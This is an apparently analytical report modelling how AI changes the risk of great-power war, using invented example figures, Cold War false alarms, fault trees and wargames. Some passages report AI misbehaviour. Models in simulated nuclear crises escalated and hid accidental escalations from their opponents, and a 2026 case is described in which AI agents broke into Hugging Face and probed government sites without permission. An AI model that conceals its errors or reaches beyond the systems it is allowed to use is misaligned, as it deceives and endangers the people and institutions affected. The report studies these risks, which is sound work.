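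Forecasts that assume no slowdown need adjusting before they can serve as weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that companies or governments slow AI development. The analyst puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 10% if they do and 60% if they don't. The weight on 2027 is then 0.3 × 10% plus 0.7 × 60%, or 45%.

### Too slow to win, too fast to stop

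Takeoff speed affects both whether a country gains a decisive lead and whether a rival can respond. In IAPS's analysis of the case where the United States is ahead, a takeoff lasting months to years could give it a decisive strategic advantage while leaving China time to notice and respond. A faster takeoff may take China by surprise, while in a slower one the United States may never gain the advantage, which would leave China little reason to attack. IAPS considers a sudden jump in ability unlikely because AI progress has so far been fairly steady.

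The next table puts invented numbers on this argument.

| Length of takeoff | Chance of a decisive lead | Chance that the rival can react in time, given such a lead | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| About a year | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| A decade | 5% | 100% | 5% |

If a rival attacks in one out of ten cases where it sees such a lead coming in time, the risk of an attack is 0.9% for the fastest takeoff, 4.2% for the middle one and 0.5% for the slowest. Weighting the three speeds at 20%, 40% and 40% gives an average risk of about 2.1%.

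Averaging the columns first would give 3.1%, about 50% higher, because the takeoffs most likely to produce a lead also leave the least time to react.

Forecasters are very unsure how fast AI will improve. The Metaculus median for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence is 28 months, and the middle half of the forecast runs from about eight months to nearly ten years. That range includes both the dangerous intermediate speeds and many of the safer slow ones. Weakly general AI is also a fairly low bar, so the most dramatic part of the change could take much less time than the full transition. In the 2023 survey of AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

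The peak in the middle depends on the rival waiting for evidence. A government that expects takeoff to last only weeks knows it may get no warning, so it might attack earlier, while the other side's project still looks ordinary. Expecting a fast takeoff can therefore raise the hazard rate in the years before takeoff, whatever the actual speed. Better preparation would move the peak towards faster takeoffs. A state that has already hidden malicious code in a rival's data centres could respond within hours, but one that has to debate a missile strike might need months.

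### What a decisive lead would require

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that ASI would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military power. If ASI improved military power gradually, other states could build their own ASI and stay roughly level. They could also see the danger early and use force or threats to halt the leader's project. The paper compares the gradual case to the Industrial Revolution, when new technology spread through several economies.

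If they are right, the risk from a decisive lead falls quickly as takeoff slows. Rivals could prevent such a lead by keeping up, which would leave them little reason to attack, or by stopping the leader by force, which may start a war. But they might not be able to keep up. IAPS notes that China's shortage of computing power could leave it behind even if it had the same models as the United States, and a decisive lead could then open up over several years.

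Katzke and Futerman see only three situations in which a state could race to ASI without a significant risk of great-power war. Its rivals might not realise how important ASI is, the state might keep its project secret, or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy nearly impossible for a project that large. The third situation could describe the United States and China if only a few months separate them. An analyst who thinks so should use a smaller increase than the example's fourfold one, at least until one side has a clear lead.

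Even with fast AI progress, a state would gain a decisive advantage only if ASI could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Fearon and Delaney give reasons to think that enough weapons would survive to retaliate. Slower progress would strengthen their case by giving states time to build new submarines or warning systems, which takes years. Forecasters are less confident. In October 2025, will_aldred's 2024 Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* stood at 30%, but it had only 34 forecasters and doesn't separate fast takeoffs from slow ones.

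Weapons that survive a first strike could also limit what a state can do with a decisive lead. IAPS distinguishes being able to win from being able to win with negligible losses. If a few Chinese missiles might still reach American cities, the United States could be able to win but still risk heavy losses, and might prefer to leave China alone. If China believed this, it would have less reason to fear American ASI. However, Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to launch their weapons in a crisis.

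### When war changes the date of AGI

A forecast of war "given AGI by 2030" doesn't measure AGI's effect on war, because war also affects when AGI arrives. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that China and the United States could fight over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes AGI seriously. When it was posted, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%. A war would probably slow AI by cutting off the supply of chips. The post cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and another in which world microprocessor production stays at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

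The post criticises AI forecasters for publishing dates that don't account for such a war. Its argument is weaker if AI research is about to become fully automated, as the November forecast implies, because an unrelated war would have little time to start before then. War might also speed up AI through military research, but traders in *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money market, gave only an 18% chance that this would outweigh the damage to the chip industry.

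Comparing the chance of war with and without AGI can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose AGI has no effect on the chance of war. The chance of war by 2030 is 10%, and the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60% if there is no war but only 20% if there is one. Both happen in 2% of futures and AGI arrives in 56%, so the chance of war given AGI is 2/56, or 3.6%. The chance of war given no AGI is 8/44, or 18%. AGI appears to greatly reduce the risk of war, but the difference arises only because war delays AGI.

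A shared cause can mislead in the other direction. Tension between the great powers may lead them to spend more on AI and also make them more likely to fight. Suppose relations are tense in half of all futures and calm in the other half. Tense futures have a 70% chance of AGI and a 15% chance of war, while calm futures have a 30% chance of AGI and a 5% chance of war. If AGI again has no effect, the chance of war is 12% in futures with AGI and 8% in those without it. The difference arises only because futures with AGI are more likely to be tense.

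The two problems need different corrections. To correct for tension, the analyst can compare futures with and without AGI separately for tense and calm relations, then average the two differences, weighting them by the overall shares of tense and calm futures. In the example both differences are zero, so the apparent four-point effect disappears. In practice, tension is harder to classify, and a race to AGI may itself cause some of it. The correction should cover only tension that has other causes, because holding all tension fixed would remove part of AGI's effect.

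To calculate the delay caused by war, the analyst should weight each AGI arrival date by the probability that AGI would arrive then if no war came first. The hazard rates then determine how often war does come first. Some forecasts are close to this form. Five forecasters at Sentinel, a small forecasting group, gave medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050 for advanced AI, assuming no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown. The analyst can use weights from such a forecast after adding back the chance of a slowdown, but shouldn't present them as the probabilities that AGI will actually arrive on those dates.

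### Forecasts that almost answer the question

No public forecasting question appears to give the chance of great-power war both with AGI by a certain date and without it, though several come close. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* had a median of 10% in 2024, with 36 forecasters. In December 2024 the range was 3% to 20%. By October 2025 the forecast had fallen to 8%, with 60 forecasters. The question's wording seems to include a world war that began before AGI, and it has no matching question about a world without AGI.

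Comparing the 8% with the forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* does not give a reliable estimate of how AGI changes the risk. The Metaculus forecast stood at 22% in September 2026, with about 3,300 forecasters, which works out at about 1.1% a year. The 8% works out at about 0.65% a year if AGI arrives in August 2033, the median AGI forecast from roughly the same time as the 8%. The difference would suggest that AGI lowers the risk of a world war by almost half, but the two groups of forecasters differ greatly in size, their forecasts are nearly a year apart, and some in the larger group had already listed the approach of AGI or ASI as a factor that raises the risk. A world war that delayed AGI for decades would also count towards the 22%, while the other question would stay open until AGI arrived.

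Another question, Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence*, covers the single event of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. In October 2024, 89 forecasters gave this a 5% chance. Dividing that by the same forecasters' chance of no AGI by 2050 would give the chance of avoiding a major conflict in a world without AGI, but the question doesn't collect that number, and the result is very sensitive to it. The implied chance of a major conflict without AGI would be 17% if they put the chance of no AGI at 6%, but 50% if they put it at 10%.

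Conditional forecasts of war would help most, and a pair already exists for a different condition. will_aldred's *US-China war before 2035?* paired a US-China war with whether the United States would have a new sea-launched cruise missile by 2030. Six forecasters put the chance of war at 10% if it did and 4% if it did not. It is hard to believe that one missile would multiply the risk by two and a half. The forecasters may have reasoned that bad relations with China would make both deployment and war more likely, which is the shared-cause problem again.

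Another option is to ask forecasters directly about causes. *AI Warning Signs*, another small play-money market, concerns whether any state will attack or threaten another before 2030 explicitly because of its AI advances. Traders put the chance at 59%. But a single threat by a minor power would be enough for the market to resolve yes, so the figure is very weak evidence about the risk of great-power war. The market would also exclude a war that AI helped to cause if the attacker gave another reason.

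## Modeling inadvertent escalation through military AI

A great-power war could also grow out of an incident that no government planned, such as a false missile warning or an autonomous vessel that rams a rival's ship. The accident model estimates how often this would happen by following dangerous incidents past the safeguards that normally stop them:

Yearly rate of war = *N* × *u* × *m* × *w*

*N* is the number of dangerous incidents a year, *u* the chance that nobody catches an incident in time, *m* the chance that a rival government then reads it as a hostile act, and *w* the chance that the rival's response leads to war. *w* corresponds to the chance of failed de-escalation in Kempkey and colleagues' Model A. Multiplying invented values of 20 incidents a year and chances of 5%, 10% and 2% gives a rate of war of 0.2% a year. The calculation excludes deliberate attacks that escalate out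 of control, because they begin with a decision.

The number of incidents, *N*, and the chance that one goes uncaught, *u*, need to describe the same kind of incident. An analyst can count every glitch, which gives a large *N* and a tiny *u*, or only grave alarms, which gives a smaller *N* and a larger *u*. Multiplying a count of minor alarms by the chance that a grave one goes uncaught would greatly exaggerate the risk.

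James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, distinguishes several kinds of unintended escalation, and Maas, Matteucci and Cooke adopt his scheme in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe. Escalation is accidental if failures by people and machines lead to nuclear use without a proper decision. It is inadvertent, in Johnson's narrower sense, if leaders act on wrong information, and catalytic if a third party starts a war between two others by tampering with one side's command systems. The four factors can describe all of these, but *m* is much higher for a catalytic incident because whoever causes it wants it to look hostile.

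### How AI could change each factor

New systems tend to fail in ways their builders did not foresee, so military AI would probably cause additional incidents in its first years. On 5 October 1960, for example, the American warning system reported a nuclear attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up its own echo from the Moon, according to *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010).

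Testing can't fully remove the risk that autonomous weapons will start a fight by mistake. In a 2017 article in *Survival*, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagined two rival swarms patrolling close to each other. Neither side could test its programs against the other's beforehand, so if one swarm mistook a glint of sunlight for a shot, the two might exchange fire before any officer noticed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. A war could be harder to undo than that crash, from which the market quickly recovered.

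Many military uses of AI would add few incidents of this kind. Maas and colleagues quote Michael Horowitz's judgement that most will be in logistics and training, where a mistake is unlikely to alarm a rival. AI could also prevent some human errors. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and reported that a missile would land near Tampa at 9:02 a.m. Alan Phillips adds in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* that the overlapping radars that could have revealed the mistake were not operating. Software that tracked satellites and labelled test data might have prevented the false alarm.

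People are more likely to catch an error if it looks like one. In June 1980 a faulty chip replaced 0s with 2s in the displays that counted incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers made no sense, so officers soon recognised a false alarm. A faulty AI system might instead present a plausible attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment is right.

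In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz et al., 2019) calls this the best-known near-accident involving automation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that an AI in control could have started a nuclear war. That depends on the AI's design, since a system that checked the satellites against ground radar might also have rejected the report.

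Adding checks helps less if they can all fail together. In November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command lost contact with three early-warning stations and with NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of false alarms. If they fail independently, only 0.25% of false alarms will get past both. If they share an AI model and its blind spots, nearly 5% could get past both, which is nearly 20 times as many.

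A rival is more likely to see hostility in an incident that it can't explain. Cyberattacks are hard to trace, and Maas and colleagues warn that an intrusion into conventional forces could look like an attack on nuclear command if the two share equipment. Drones monitoring missile submarines could look like scouts for a first strike. Fabricated messages could also make a true explanation harder to believe. But AI might help investigators trace an intrusion, and governments could use the new US–China incident channel to explain one.

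Speed affects what happens after a misreading. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz argued that governments that fear losing a war at machine speed will feel more pressure to escalate, including by striking first. Full automation would leave people the least opportunity to stop an escalation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system could launch missiles semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. Maas and colleagues find that few states now seem interested in fully automating such decisions.

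Automation could also discourage a violent response. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A rival that believes such a threat may hold back after an incident, but if it responds with force anyway, people may be unable to call off the retaliation.

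The table shows how moderate changes in every factor combine. All the inputs are invented.

| | Without AI | AI mostly harmful | AI mostly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Chance that nobody catches one in time | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a rival reads it as hostile | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Chance that the response leads to war | 2% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Yearly rate of war | 0.20% | 1.35% | 0.09% |

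In the harmful case, the rate of war rises nearly sevenfold, even though no factor more than doubles. In the helpful case, it falls by more than half, even though there are 50% more incidents. Over ten years, AI adds 10.6 percentage points to the probability of war in the harmful case and subtracts 1.1 in the helpful case. Counting AI accidents is therefore not enough to tell whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war.

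### The race between the clock and the check

The danger of shorter decision times depends on how long people need to identify a false alarm. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models both times for the United States and Russia. It puts the average time needed to resolve a first alarm at between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5. In calm times, American leaders would probably have about 15 minutes to decide how to respond to missiles launched from Russian territory, but might have none if the missiles came from a nearby submarine.

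If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 3.5 minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved after *t* minutes is exp(−*t*/3.5). That is 1.4% after 15 minutes and 24% after five. Weapons that cut the decision time from 15 minutes to five would therefore leave 17 times as many alarms unresolved when leaders must decide.

If AI also halved the time needed to resolve an alarm, 5.7% of alarms would still be unresolved after five minutes, about four times the original share. If it halved the resolution time but the time available stayed at 15 minutes, the share would fall to about 0.02%. Cutting both times in the same proportion would leave the share unchanged. An argument that AI "speeds up war" therefore needs to account for both the time available to resolve an alarm and the time needed to do so.

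Governments can also gain time without AI. Barrett and colleagues find that the risk of inadvertent nuclear war falls if each country keeps its missile submarines further from the other's borders or lowers its alert level for part of the time. They add that analysts should check how these measures affect the risk of deliberate attack before recommending either.

### The Cold War false alarms

The United States had 1,152 moderately serious false alarms of nuclear attack from 1977 to 1984, or 144 a year, and none led to war. They were about one in 18 of the 20,784 false indications from its warning systems in that period.

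The United States assessed alarms in three stages. A signal from one kind of sensor prompted a missile display conference, where operators examined it. If another kind of sensor seemed to confirm the signal, officers held a threat assessment conference. If they had high confidence in the threat, they called a missile attack conference and briefed the president. Sheena Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* reports 3,703 routine conferences, 148 conferences to evaluate possible attacks and five threat assessment conferences from January 1979 to June 1980. The United States is not known to have held a missile attack conference.

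The counts are not entirely consistent. Barrett and colleagues cite between 43 and 255 display conferences a year for 1977 to 1983, but either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year, which cannot add up to five in 18 months. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes a threat assessment conference held in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile. A month later, an exercise tape on NORAD's computers showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers checked with radar stations and satellites and ended the resulting conference within six minutes.

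Opinions differ on how close these alarms came to war. An opinion piece by the defence news site Warrior Maven calls the claims of near misses greatly exaggerated, because a 1980 Senate study found that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that several safeguards have to fail together, and that only one or two did in most past incidents. It still considers the failures serious because they happen routinely and leave fewer safeguards in place. But five threat assessments are a small sample. If none of the five went further, the chance of the next one doing so could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

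The absence of war is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. At a constant yearly rate *h*, the chance of no war in *T* years is exp(−*hT*). The 95% upper limit on *h* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*T*. That limit is about 37% a year for the eight years from 1977 to 1984, and about 4% a year for the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

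These are upper limits, not estimates of the risk. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was 37% a year, but the eight-year record is too short to rule it out. Even the 4% limit is about three times the rate implied by 80,000 Hours' estimate for great-power wars of all kinds.

The large number of alarms does not tighten the yearly limit. With 1,152 alarms and no war, the chance that one alarm leads to war is below 0.26% at the same confidence. Multiplying that by 144 alarms a year again gives a yearly limit of 37%. Only ten alarms in those eight years would have given a much higher limit per alarm, but about the same yearly limit.

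The rate of false alerts was not constant either. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* reports that after the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, NORAD built a separate site for testing software and changed the format of its warning messages. These changes made the same mistakes less likely, so the old rate probably overstates the later risk from those faults. But the historical record includes no faults that only AI would introduce.

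It also leaves out much of what happened in the Soviet Union. Podvig (2025) finds almost no documentary evidence about accidents there, but is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Analysts can therefore use the list of the most serious Soviet incidents with some caution, but they have no Soviet equivalent of the 1,152.

### Why a crisis changes the calculation

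Crises make false alarms both more common and more dangerous. In October 1962 the United States rushed unfinished radar stations into service, and one that had just opened in Texas mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. That same month, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder that turned out to be a bear, and a badly wired alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent nuclear-armed fighters towards the runway. The pilots knew there would be no drills at that alert level, so they thought a world war had begun.

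Crises also weaken the checks. According to the nuclear-command expert Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and signs of attack from any two were enough for high confidence. During a crisis, intelligence may already suggest an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough. NORAD would also treat the loss of a sensor to presumed enemy action as a sign of attack. A cyber agent that disabled a radar in a crisis, even by mistake, could therefore provide false evidence of a missile attack.

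Suppose single-sensor alarms occur 100 times a year, a figure within the recorded range. A 13-day crisis would see about 3.6 of them. On the earlier assumptions, an average of 0.05 alarms would remain unresolved if leaders had 15 minutes to decide, and 0.85 if they had five. Much of the harm from shorter decision times would therefore occur during crises. An analyst who multiplied yearly averages for *N*, *u*, *m* and *w* would miss this, because all four rise together in a crisis. It is safer to calculate separate rates for calm and crisis and weight them by the time spent in each.

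### Published fault trees

A fault tree, which engineers use to assess nuclear power stations, works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) had already modelled whether leaders in a crisis would have time to tell a false alarm from an attack, but did not estimate how often crises occur. Barrett and colleagues included that estimate in their fault tree and modelled calm periods and crises separately. Their base case allows a mistaken launch in either, while an alternative case assumes that leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis. They also include nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

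Their median estimate for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. Coincidentally, this report used the same 0.9% earlier as the rate of great-power wars of all kinds without AI. Both figures could be right only if false alarms between those two countries accounted for nearly all the risk of great-power war. The top of the interval looks too high, because the model assumes that present procedures date from about 1975, and at 7% a year there would be only a 3% chance of 51 years without such a war.

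Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how leaders would respond to a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* cases in which leaders did not launch, the average of the updated distribution is 1/(*n* + 2). They count one case in calm times, in 1995, when Russian leaders chose not to retaliate after their warning system flagged a Norwegian research rocket as a possible American missile. The average is therefore 33% in calm times and 50% in a crisis, for which they count no cases.

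Those alarming figures mainly reflect the lack of data. Also counting the Soviet alarm of 1983, which Barrett and colleagues place one stage lower, would reduce the figure for calm times to 25%.

Later work has done more to widen the range of scenarios than to narrow the probability estimates. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war and allowed for wars that begin with conventional fighting. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's paper for RAND, used simpler trees for three routes to an inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war and found that the United States had no method it used consistently to assess the risk.

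To add military AI to such a tree, an analyst would change its inputs and compare the results. The ratio of the two results can be much less uncertain than either one. If AI's only effect were to double the frequency of serious alarms, the rate of inadvertent war would double whatever the starting rate. But AI's marginal contribution depends on the starting rate. Doubling adds 0.9 percentage points a year at the median of Barrett and colleagues' estimate and only 0.02 at the bottom of their interval.

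### Crises played by people

Simulated crises can't show how often incidents occur, because the organisers create the incidents. They are more useful for studying how people might interpret an incident and respond.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which people commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which an opponent could easily miss. One wargame shows that the mechanism is plausible but can't show how common it would be.

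*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of another RAND exercise. Participants played the president's senior national-security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they wanted above all to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents had spread as widely as the scenario described.

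This suggests that *m* is not a fixed number for cyber incidents. It depends on how quickly investigators can trace an attack and whether leaders wait for them. If investigators have a 70% chance of clearing a suspected country before leaders act, and leaders would blame that country half the time without an answer, *m* is 15%. If they have only a 20% chance, *m* is 40%. (These figures are invented.)

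### Crises played by language models

Researchers began testing language models in simulated military crises before governments had said much about using them in real ones. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

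Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software had a small probability of replacing a side's choice with a more escalatory one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

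Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The side responsible never told its opponent that the escalation was accidental, and the opponent treated it as deliberate. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

Because Payne set the accident rate, the 18 games provide no evidence about *N*. The models' silence after an accident is more informative, because it suggests that *m* could be high if governments relied on such models to handle one. Real governments have reasons to explain themselves and ways to do so, including the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. A human official who received the models' advice could also call the other government.

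Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler design to test which conditions lead a model to recommend military intervention. He wrote 640 versions of five scenarios, varying seven conditions such as the expected casualties and the chance of victory. He gave each version to GPT-4o mini 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average was 34.9. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while the negative consequences of war had much smaller effects. The experiment concerns deliberate intervention, so it bears on *w* only indirectly, through what a model might recommend after an incident.

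Neither study gives a real-world probability of war. A score of 34.9 does not mean that the model would invade 35% of the time. The score also depends heavily on the choice of model. When Chupilkin tried others, the average ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Many other details that differ between a game and a real crisis might change a model's behaviour as much as the deadline did.

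Payne's games also began in a crisis, so at most they describe what happens after one starts. They had winners and losers but no real casualties. Differences within an experiment are more informative than its overall level of violence. An analyst might use those differences to judge whether deadlines make an AI adviser more aggressive, and then adjust *w* up or down, but would still have to guess by how much.

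### Unauthorised intrusions in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and probed US government websites without permission. *N* is meant to count incidents like these, in which AI agents reach outside systems without being ordered to.

*N* is hard to estimate from these cases. The nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face acted together, so they count as one incident. Two independent incidents in a year would give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 a year for the underlying rate. Companies may also have missed some intrusions or not disclosed them. The rate probably depends on how many agents are running and what they are allowed to do, and it could rise quickly as companies and armed forces deploy more of them. Military agents would have different tasks and safeguards, so their rate could be higher or lower.

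These incidents are not evidence about *m* or *w*, because the known targets gave no rival power much reason to suspect that it was under attack. Even if two such intrusions had hit Chinese government systems and Beijing had accepted an innocent explanation both times, the chance that it would interpret the next one as hostile could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

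## Combining deliberate and inadvertent routes to war

A single estimate of AI's contribution to the risk of war has to include both the wars governments choose and those they enter inadvertently. Analysts model the two separately because their causes, evidence and remedies differ. A preventive war begins with a judgement about future power. The evidence comes from leaders who considered attacking a rising rival, and the remedies are deterrence and credible promises. Inadvertent wars begin with a fault or a misreading, so analysts study false alarms and near misses, and the remedies are better sensors, hotlines and more time to decide.

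Some writers doubt that inadvertent wars are common enough to matter. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) finds that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without leaders' authorisation. When Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962, for example, American leaders chose not to retaliate. In the Perry World House volume, Mueller also presumes that wars do not start by accident. But a leader can authorise a hostile act without choosing a war, so an analyst needs more than the test of authorisation to judge whether a war was deliberate.

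### Two tests for sorting a war

A war is deliberate if someone with the authority to use force ordered the first hostile act and either intended a major war or accepted one as a likely result. A deliberate war is preventive if the aim was to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A war is inadvertent if nobody with that authority ordered the first hostile act, or if a leader ordered it but misjudged where it would lead.

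Such misjudgements are easy to make because the limits that matter in a conflict exist in the minds of those fighting it, as the RAND monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* explains. In 1995, for example, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took this as a major escalation.

The second test is a matter of degree. A leader who sees a 5% chance of major war and one who sees a 60% chance are both taking a risk, so the analyst has to decide in advance how high the chance must be before the leader counts as having accepted war. Lowering that cutoff reclassifies some inadvertent wars as deliberate.

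### Three hard cases

Suppose China secretly hires criminals to cut the power to an American data centre, the United States traces the attack and retaliates, and a war follows. China ordered the first hostile act, but probably hired criminals to avoid a war. IAPS warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. The war would therefore be inadvertent, although the motive for the sabotage was preventive.

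An analyst who adds up only the estimates from the accident and preventive-attack models can also miss this case. The accident model excludes it because the sabotage begins with a decision, and the basic condition for preventive attack excludes it because China was not choosing a war. Covert sabotage therefore needs its own estimate, such as one from a chained decomposition.

An attack on Taiwan motivated partly by its chip factories is easier to classify as deliberate, if China accepted that American intervention was likely. But the tests do not measure how much of the risk comes from AI. If the yearly chance of such a war were 0.5% with the chip motive and 0.4% without it (both invented figures), AI would account for 0.1 percentage points and other causes for the remaining 0.4. The war would be preventive only if China attacked to stop a rival from growing stronger, for instance by cutting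 off chips for American AI, so a war to seize the factories would need a separate rate.

A war's targets and its first incident can both mislead analysts about its cause. Mueller notes that either side in a war over Taiwan might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its opponent, even if AI had not caused the war. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue that a military mishap might serve as a pretext for war but not as its cause. If China used a collision at sea as an excuse for a planned invasion, the analyst should apply the tests to the order to invade, not to the collision.

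An AI warning error during a crisis over AGI is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an AI system falsely reports incoming missiles and a leader orders a retaliatory strike. By both tests the war is deliberate, because the leader authorised the strike and accepted a major war. Yet the leader acted only because war seemed to have already started. HCSS's *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), a study of escalation between Russia and the West, classifies an attack based on erroneous intelligence as unintentional.

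The second test therefore needs an exception for leaders who wrongly believe an attack is under way, but the exception should not cover every mistaken belief. A government that attacks because it wrongly expects a rival to develop AGI in two years has still chosen war when it could have had peace, so its war is preventive.

### The dispute over 1914

Historians have argued for a century about how to classify the First World War. The first test is easy to apply because Austria-Hungary's government declared war on Serbia and the great powers mobilised on their governments' orders. The second test is much harder to apply. Schroeder (2025), in *Prudence vs Recklessness*, observes that the debate is about the aims and decisions that caused the war rather than who initiated the crisis.

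Statements by a single leader, the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, support both readings. On 30 July 1914 he told Prussian ministers that governments wanted peace but had lost control. In 1918 he said the war was "in a certain sense" a preventive war, because military commanders had thought Germany could fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later. Marc Trachtenberg quotes both remarks in *New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017).

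Trachtenberg accepts that preventive thinking influenced Germany but finds similar thinking in France and Russia. In the same forum, Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a local one. Copeland reads the war as preventive for Germany and closer to preemptive for its opponents. Thomas Otte, whom Trachtenberg cites, denies that Bethmann was considering a preventive war and says he wanted to confine the fighting to Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

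In *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, Lieber rejects the inadvertent reading altogether. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, expected it to be long and bloody, and did not lose control of events. On this account, the war was deliberate, but ambition was a more important motive than fear of decline.

The answer may also depend on the date. According to a diary account of a meeting on 5 July, German leaders thought Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. If they believed this, they had not yet accepted a European war as likely, though they may have by the end of the month.

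The prevailing view of the First World War's origins has changed several times. Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?* describes a 1930s consensus that blamed impersonal forces. Fritz Fischer overturned it in the 1960s by arguing that Germany had planned the war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) then moved the debate towards shared responsibility. An analyst who followed the experts might have called the war inadvertent in 1935 and deliberate after reading Fischer.

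How an analyst classifies a single war can affect estimates because there have been so few great-power wars. If an analyst had five past wars and called three of them deliberate, including the First World War, reclassifying that war as inadvertent would cut the deliberate share from 60% to 40%. The total would still be five, so history gives better evidence about the overall rate of war than about how that rate divides between the two routes.

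### Adding the routes as competing hazards

Several possible causes of a first war are competing hazards, because whichever cause produces a war first ends the period of peace. If the rates are constant and the causes operate independently, the analyst adds their yearly rates. Write *H* for the sum and *h* for the rate of one cause. The chance that this cause produces the first war within *T* years is

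(*h*/*H*) × [1 − exp(−*HT*)]

The expression in square brackets is the chance of any war, and *h*/*H* is the share of first wars that come from this cause.

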